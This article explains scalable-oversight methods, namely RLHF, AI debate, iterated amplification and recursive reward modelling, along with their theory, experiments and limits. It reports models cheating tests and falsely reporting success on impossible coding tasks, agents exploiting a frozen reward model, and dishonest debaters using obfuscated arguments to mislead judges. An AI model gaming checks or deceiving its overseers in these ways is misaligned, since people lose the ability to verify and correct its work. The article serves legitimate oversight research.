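# Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling: adversarial and cooperative ways of checking AI work

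## The problem: training AI on work people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot reliably judge alone. It arises mainly in training. A machine-learning system improves by adjusting to a training signal, meaning the labels, scores or rewards that mark some outputs as better than others. In a board game, this signal comes from the rules. For much other work, it comes from a person, and the system then has trouble learning distinctions that the person cannot make. In 2018, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for overcoming this limit: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. All three use AI systems to help a person supervise AI systems.

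### Learning from demonstrations and from ratings

The most direct way to supply a training signal is to do the task and record the result. A person labels photographs, steers a robot arm or writes good answers to questions, and the model learns to reproduce what the person did. This is a form of supervised learning. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. Imitators that do beat people typically carry out the same actions faster and with fewer mistakes. Demonstrations also leave out much of what makes an expert good. If the key step in solving a problem was an analogy with a very different problem, the recorded actions show little of it.

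Ratings solve part of this problem, because people can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used only these judgements to train agents (AI systems that act in an environment) in simulated robotics and Atari video games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to score by hand, so the researchers trained a second neural network to predict the person's choices. This network is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how a person would score an output.

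The mathematics is short. The reward model gives each clip a total score, R. The researchers assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

so equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means that the person picks A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent meanwhile learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of reward, with the reward model's scores standing in for the reward. Both processes run at once, so the person keeps seeing fresh behaviour and the new comparisons keep correcting the reward model. With about an hour of human feedback a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write down a reward by hand.

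Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked alternative outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

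This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was central to the success of ChatGPT, but it is now only one part of the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a revision dated November 2026, places RLHF between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example answers. Verifiable rewards are used for tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the result. They remove the need for a human judge, but only where somebody can write that program.

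### Where both methods run out

Some tasks have no automatic checker and no human competent to judge them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale", and its examples include economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. The paper works through the choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained to imitate human judgements of such designs would repeat people's mistakes. Training it on the long-run results of transit systems would avoid this, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

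Developers tend instead to pick something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. For instance, they might use users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reports, which can be raised by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the users. A reward model is also a proxy. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from an Atari game in which an agent was trained against a frozen reward model, meaning one that received no further human corrections. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score plummeted. Anyone can detect this failure in Atari by looking at the score, but a transit plan has no equivalent score to check.

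The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted as this worry has grown. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for the problem of supervising AI with limited time. In its example, a user who inspected an office for a few hours could judge a robot's cleaning quite well, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the supervisor's competence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written mostly at the AI company Anthropic, defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Giving the supervisor more time does not solve this problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025)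 uses the term more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

Bowman and colleagues also suggested studying the problem before such systems exist, by choosing tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. Because the specialists know the right answers, researchers can measure how close the non-specialists get with help. In the group's own trial, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done by themselves.

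How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Fuzziness by itself does little harm. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. The problem arises on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of the next model. Training on human approval then teaches a model to produce work that looks right, and the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

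Bowkis and colleagues have only indirect evidence for this argument. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers could count those cases because they knew that no honest solution existed. They would not have that advantage on a research question that is hard to judge. Scientists have often corrected bad judgements through repeated attempts. Physicists, for example, believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and a better theory forced them to give it up. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may not get a second try.

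### Checking is often easier than producing

All of this would be close to hopeless if judging work took as much skill as doing it. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. RLHF already relies on this, as the backflip example shows.

Their clearest example comes from computer science. The problem is to find a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. With known methods, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of towns. If 20 towns are all connected to each other, there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips, and on a map with fewer roads, perhaps only one of them, or none, uses roads that exist. Checking a proposed trip takes only 20 steps, each of which ticks off a town and confirms that the road to the next one exists. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form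 a class called NP, and problems that are quick to solve form a class called P. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, and Leike and colleagues count that as support for their assumption.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it, and Leike and colleagues concede an exception for yes-or-no questions. If the question is only whether a map has a round trip that visits every city exactly once, a one-word answer gives the judge nothing to check, and the judge has to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is correct. Leike and colleagues reply that checking becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to come up with. That works well when the answer is "yes", because the explanation is the trip itself, but less well when the answer is "no", because nobody knows how to write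 a short, easily checked proof for every map that lacks such a trip.

A further weakness of explanations is that even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from this problem. The paper ranks tasks where this can happen as harder than those people can only judge, which are in turn harder than those they can demonstrate. One could train a system to point out flaws as well as to give answers, but a reported flaw may itself be mistaken, so somebody has to check the report, and then any objection to it. People who cannot check the work alone therefore need help checking it and some reason to trust that help.

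### Three proposals from 2018

Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge who picks the winner. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, also at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification (IDA), which trains a model to match a person working with copies of that model, then repeats the step with the improved model. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling (RRM), in which agents that have already been trained help a person evaluate the next agent.

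The researchers behind these proposals were in close contact. Christiano, Leike and Amodei had all worked on the 2017 paper in which the simulated robot learned its backflip. Irving and colleagues write that "we found debate while trying to better understand amplification", although the amplification paper came out some months after theirs. They end by remarking that if there are two such proposals, there are probably more. They thank Leike for comments on early versions of debate, and Leike and colleagues thank Christiano, Irving and Amodei in their own paper.

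Debate is the only one of the three methods with a built-in opponent, and it uses some ideas from game theory. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess, so no bargain could leave both players better off. Self-play means training a model by having it play against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. At the start both sides move at random, so a slight improvement is enough to win, and every improvement makes the next opponent harder to beat. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way.

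A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the opponent would switch to paper. At equilibrium, both players pick each move at random a third of the time. When AI systems are trained by playing a game, the designer sets only the rules and the reward, and what the players learn to do depends on what wins. The designer has to hope that play near the equilibrium is the behaviour they wanted, and that training gets there. A learner could instead keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge, though it had worked very well in Go and chess.

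Go also shows why a contest might help a weak judge. A novice shown a single move by AlphaZero cannot tell whether it is good. If a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two finish the game, the novice only has to see who has the higher score. It is much less clear whether arguments about transit plans or research findings behave like games of Go, and after eight years there is little practical evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Bowkis and colleagues name all three 2018 proposals and say it is unclear whether any of them works for the fuzzy research tasks that worry them most.

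Work since 2018 has raised two recurring questions. The first is how the schemes differ. The answer is not obvious, because Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification, and Irving and colleagues describe changes that would bring debate and amplification closer together. The second is when checking should be a contest, in which one party gains by showing that another is wrong, and when it should be a joint effort to reach a correct result.

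## Debate: two models argue before a judge

Irving and colleagues designed debate so that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still pick the winner, much as a novice can read the score at the end of a game of Go.

### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
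4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win as often as possible.

The question might be "Should we interview Eve?", with a résumé and links to Eve's past work attached. The human judge follows a written instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In most games, a reward model can replace the human judge. The model can be weaker than the debaters as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and researchers can test it by having people judge the same debates.

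The debate is necessary only during training. When somebody later uses the model, it can stop after step 2 and give its answer. If training has worked, the model could have defended that answer against a strong opponent.

Some questions and answers are too big for a judge to examine in full, such as a photograph with ten billion pixels or a 100-page report. The debaters then show the judge only the small parts they are arguing about. This works only if the judge can trust that those parts are genuine. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

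### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favours him again. A judge who ended the game as soon as they felt sure would have missed the passport problem or its solution. The game should end when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the verdict, and resigns.

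A full comparison would also include that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is warm in summer but it is now February, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. These points, the replies to them and the replies to those replies form a tree that is far too big to show to anyone. The debate follows a single path through the tree, which can stand for the whole because both debaters chose it while trying to win. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have raised it. So when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her other objections would have failed too. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, since a weak Alice might have overlooked the decisive point.

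For the same reason, a debater who switches answers loses. Suppose Alice, instead of mentioning the passport, had said "Wait, no... Hawaii!" Hawaii may well be the best choice, but by switching to it she concedes that Bali beat Alaska, so Bob should win. This rule would be odd for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but in training it teaches Alice to open with Hawaii next time. It also keeps debates short, because if debaters could switch to a new line of argument whenever they were losing, the judge would have to go through the entire tree.

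A debater also wins by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas in competitive debating between people, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. Letting a single flaw decide the debate causes problems when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, any one of which could be wrong without making the conclusion wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They wanted experiments before trusting this approach, since people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

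### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true has to be tested for each kind of question. A game between people gave the researchers an informal reason for optimism. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, says that the spot is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below it, and the liar needs another lie to explain why there isn't. Players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

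Even if lies are hard to maintain, the judge has to recognise the refutation. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting better ones or training them, but admit that people may still not judge well enough. The method isn't working if the judge's opinion still swings with every statement at the end of the debate, which is easy to measure.

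The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one may get away with lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Self-play mostly solves this problem. Speaking order may still give one debater an advantage, but researchers can measure this and correct for it, for instance by running each debate in both orders.

Training then has to produce nearly optimal debaters, and it could plausibly fail. If both debaters learn to be honest, they no longer have lies to refute and could forget how to refute them, so one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Even nearly optimal debaters might not be nearly honest. Finally, the trained model must be about as capable as one trained without debate, because otherwise developers have a reason to skip debate.

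One worry is that a contest in persuasion will train models to deceive. Part of the reply is that the proposal doesn't require either debater to lie. Debaters choose their own answers, and if they choose the same one, they compete to support it best. They can also say that a question is too hard to answer, if they can defend that against an opponent who disagrees. Most later experiments instead assign one debater a wrong answer to defend, so that researchers can measure whether the debater with the right answer wins. If an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose would learn it. But experiments that assign sides don't test whether debaters would actually make that choice in training.

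### A first test on handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues assigned sides in their experiment too. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, because language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw almost none of it. This gap in information represented the gap in ability between a future AI system and a person.

The judge was a small neural network. The researchers trained it to recognise digits from either four or six pixels, picked at random from the bright part of the image, and then froze it. In the game, an honest debater named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel each until the judge had seen four or six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. A search program, rather than a trained network, picked each debater's moves, simulating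 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the share of images for which the judge chose the right digit. Debate helped in every case, and it helped far more when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, a commitment like the rule against switching in the vacation example. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so the liar could aim for whichever one the pixels revealed so far made plausible.

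The two results are not quite comparable, because the judge chose between two digits when facing a committed liar but among ten when working from random pixels. This made the judge's task easier in the debate. However, the researchers also favoured the liar by trying all nine possible lies for each image and giving the liar the win if any succeeded. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, for example, probably because the rules allowed only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

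These results may not carry over well to language. The liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which accurate pixels to reveal, whereas a liar using words can also invent facts, be vague, shift definitions partway through and dodge questions. The search program also had access to the judge, so the result shows what near-perfect play achieves but not that training would produce such play.

### Obfuscated arguments

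In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people, many of them about physics problems, with human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning was more useful. The researchers added cross-examination to prevent this. With AI debaters, the organisers would save a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, and the opponent could question that copy, which would not know how the debate had continued.

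Researchers found no remedy for one trick, the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can feasibly find it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long whose factors nobody has published. A computer can quickly establish that it has prime factors other than itself, because fast tests can tell prime numbers from composite ones without finding the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater denies that it has any, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest opponent who could always tell which half to attack could repeat the step, halving the range each time, and find a factor within about two thousand rounds. Factoring such numbers is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty, so the honest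 debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof that the fast test works. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's has a hidden flaw. Any step the judge examines will be correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly correct if it comes from the dishonest one.

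Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring huge numbers, so this case worried them less than the physics debates, where a dishonest debater could follow a general recipe. The debater finds a claim related to their answer that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim, use it to support their answer, and repeat the process. After enough rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough plausible falsehoods to prove whatever they want. The researchers believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

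Honest arguments on the same questions looked uncomfortably similar to the dishonest ones. An honest argument that was less than half written out already had around 30 separate claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on one of them. An expert may believe something because of experience and a feel for the subject. The version of the argument that a layperson can follow is then much longer and structured differently, so the expert may be unable to spot the bad step in it.

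Random checks are more reliable when an argument can survive a few errors. Suppose a judge checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single step is false, the judge will miss it 99% of the time. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 250 steps are false, the judge will find at least one of those errors about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few, but they thought many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

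Iterated amplification has the same problem, even though it involves no opponent. It also relies on decomposition, splitting a question into easier parts, and some of those parts may be ones the model cannot answer correctly. The resulting wrong answer can look just like a right one until somebody works through the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Writing the whole argument down

In the theory behind the 2018 proposal, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the flaw in its opponent's argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs only modestly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and still wins against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

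The first debater writes out the complete argument in steps a person could check. The second debater names a step that looks wrong, and the judge examines only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. This would suit training a model to draft long legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions but no expert could read every draft the model produces.

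People disagree about many steps, and the protocol allows for that. Suppose one debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and excludes a study for bad methods. It must state the probability that a person would agree the study is flawed, say 75%. If the other debater objects, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed, and loses if the share is far from that.

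The proof requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to these judgements. A number K measures this sensitivity. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K points. The judge's workload grows with K squared. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. The researchers did not tune those constants for practical use, so the result shows how the workload grows but gives little indication of its actual size.

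A more basic limitation is that the 2023 protocol requires somebody to write the full argument. Debate was originally appealing because two strong debaters could explore a tree of arguments too large to write down. For a large software change, the protocol would require documentation of how and why every part of the code works, complete enough to answer any objection in advance.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

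*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to exploring a single path and changed the second debater's task. In earlier versions, Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob must pick the false one, which he can't do when the argument is obfuscated. In the new protocol, Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

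A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward according to how far Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. Together these imply a new probability for the question that Alice has just split.
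4. If the new figure differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats on it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

These rules let Bob defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part the same way, his next error will probably be about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gets almost nothing.

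But Bob could try the same vagueness against an honest argument, doubting every part slightly and letting the doubts add up to a rejection. To rule this out, the researchers require the honest argument to be stable. They define stability with a number ρ (rho). If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, errors in a quarter of those favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, can be enough to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps where every step must hold, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

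The guarantee is deliberately asymmetric. An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every part of it correctly. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol will therefore reject some true answers whose only known arguments are fragile, because it cannot distinguish those arguments from false ones. Answers supported by mathematical proofs are an obvious example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical steps to a formal proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on accumulated evidence.

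This theorem is hard to apply to actual training for several reasons. The bound on how much more computation Bob needs than Alice grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims per round, and one factor in it is already about a billion at ten sub-claims. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way. The early version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

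Those three and Brown-Cohen then published a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again splits her claim into parts, but this time she also says which parts are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a part at random, with odds that he calculates from the structure of the argument.

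Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her because 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support her, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't support her. If she had claimed only 50, one miscounted paper could overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it would be one in 50. He would then object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

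If every paper's claim splits in the same way, three layers deep, the full tree has 970,299 end points. One debate has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim at the top, so around 190 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know where the lie is. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average and required Bob to adapt to Alice.

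Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by putting questions to people. The number of questions any such protocol needs also grows by a factor of ρ with each layer, so fragile arguments still require many questions. Finding out how much real scientific or legal reasoning is stable enough for debate would take studies of actual arguments, not a proof.

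### How much the judge has to read

Debate also takes up the human judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits (single yes-or-no symbols) of the question and the debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They put the answer at around 20 for a question a million bits long.

The method is a strict form of the one in which Alice writes everything down. It treats the judge's whole task as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes out the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits: the two inputs and the result Alice gave. Naming one of a million operations takes 20 bits, and each doubling of the circuit adds one more, so for a circuit with a trillion operations the judge would read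 about 43 bits in all. The researchers also proved that if the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits for a million-bit question, and that letting the judge read at random lowers this number by at most a few.

This result is encouraging about the judge's workload, but it measures that workload in bits, which are much smaller than sentences. It also models the judge as a circuit that both debaters know in advance, unlike a person weighing evidence. Finally, it returns to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always name the faulty operation. With limited computing power, he could not do this against an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had realistic limits, and whether debates between language models would come close to these figures.

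## Iterated amplification: a person working with copies of the model

In iterated amplification, a person works on a hard question by asking copies of the model easier questions. Each round of training makes the copies more helpful, so the person can take on harder questions in the next round.

### The team, and the model that copies it

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H and several copies of X working as a team. The team answers a question in four steps:

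1. H reads the question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H reads that answer and asks another subquestion, and so on, up to a fixed number.
4. H uses the subanswers to answer the original question.

To decide which of two transit designs is better, H might ask the copies to compare their costs, compare their usefulness and look for risks. H then has to make a value judgement about how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth.

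AlphaZero was trained in a similar way. A search that used the current network found better moves than the network did alone, and the network learned to match the search. But a transit plan has no score like the one in Go, so in amplification the goal is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the answers. X has to learn this goal while also learning to do the work.

A person would be too slow to take part in every training example, so the researchers add a second model, H', that imitates H. Four processes then run in parallel:

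1. H and the copies of X answer sample questions, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H' trains on these records to predict what H would ask or conclude.
3. H' takes H's place in the team, and the new team answers many more questions.
4. X trains on those questions and answers by ordinary supervised learning.

H' only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples than X. But its training can't stop early, because H reacts to X's subanswers, which keep changing.

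Amplification means building a team that does better than X, and distillation (the D in IDA) means training X to match that team. After distillation, X answers questions directly, without help from the rest of the team. It is trained only on questions and final answers, so it doesn't have to reason by the steps the team used. Christiano and colleagues consider this a strength, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole. The drawback is that the team's subquestions don't show how X reached a particular answer.

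### From random answers to long calculations

X starts out answering at random, so at first H gets no useful help. One of the paper's test problems, permutation powering, shows how the team gets going anyway. Imagine a machine that shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way every time. Write σ(x) for the place where the card in position x ends up after one shuffle, and σ^k(x) for its place after k shuffles. H can look up the result of a single shuffle, and splits longer questions in half:

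σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

For an odd number of shuffles, H adds one more lookup at the end.

H can work out two or three shuffles from lookups alone, and X learns to copy those answers. The team can then handle four to seven shuffles. To find where a card goes after six, H asks X where it goes after three, then asks where a card in that new position goes after three more. Once X has learned these answers, the team can handle up to 15 shuffles, then 31, then 63. The range doubles each time, but H never has to ask X more than two questions or look up more than one shuffle.

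Some accuracy is lost at each stage because X is slightly worse than the team it imitates, and the team needs several subanswers to all be correct. If X is right 99% of the time about three shuffles and its mistakes are independent, both halves of a six-shuffle answer will be right about 98% of the time. In the experiment, the loss from one stage to the next was slight.

If the copying were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the person could consult a machine that answers exactly as the person would with access to that same machine. This ideal is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It amounts to a tree of people who each pass subquestions down to the next level. If everyone asks ten questions, the tenth level down has ten billion people. Nobody could run such a tree, but training doesn't require it, because each round uses only one level of splitting and relies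 on X for everything below it. HCH is useful as a definition of what the trained model is supposed to approximate, namely a person's judgement after a great deal of help. It is an open question whether the answers would still reflect that person's judgement after passing through so many people.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems with known answers. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the person.

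| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is a card after many identical shuffles? | Two runs of half the length | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables first | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
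| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total over all entries matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of queries in the table and the answers to simple lookups, such as the result of one shuffle. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce the answers that X learned from.

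The algorithm for shortest paths is the most interesting because it has no direct method for finding the first step. It takes one candidate from X, gets a second by querying X again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever X estimates is closer to the destination. X's guesses improve because comparing two steps is easier than finding a good one.

These results show that training can be stable when the model learns from a team made of its own copies. Christiano and colleagues say they "don't shed any light" on whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate such messy splitting. The experiments also didn't test how to choose practice questions. X has to practise on every kind of subquestion that might come up. In the toy tasks, the subquestions closely resembled the original question, but a question about transit leads to others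 about interest rates, likely delays and the cost of comparable projects. Somebody would have to make sure X had practised on all of them.

### The assumption that a team does better

The method's key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. The coordination can be inefficient, since X can learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another if the task is hard to do in parallel. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests. They don't expect these problems among copies trained only to answer the question in front of them.

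But members of a human team usually know what the project is for and can talk to each other for months, while a copy of X gets a subquestion and perhaps a little background. Factored cognition is the idea that complex thinking can be divided into small, self-contained parts, each solvable by somebody who doesn't know the wider task. This is much easier to believe of shuffled cards than of a detective novel, where a dull detail in chapter two may turn out to identify the murderer.

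### People working in small pieces

Ought, a research organisation, tested the idea on people in late 2018. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on 40 mathematical programming problems. Each left notes and code for the next person, who had seen none of the earlier work. One programmer alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the problems.

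In the longest chain, which had 41 people, a one-line bug was still there at the end because nobody could both understand the problem and find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled that progress was easiest when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In a few other cases, reading the notes took up the whole turn.

This is weak evidence against amplification because the players were new to the game, 15 of the 40 problems had at most five people each, and nobody ran a proper comparison with solo work. Each person in a relay also takes on the whole problem, whereas amplification divides it into a tree of separate questions.

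Ought (2020) then used a tree and asked people to check arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system rejected the claim if even one step was weak.

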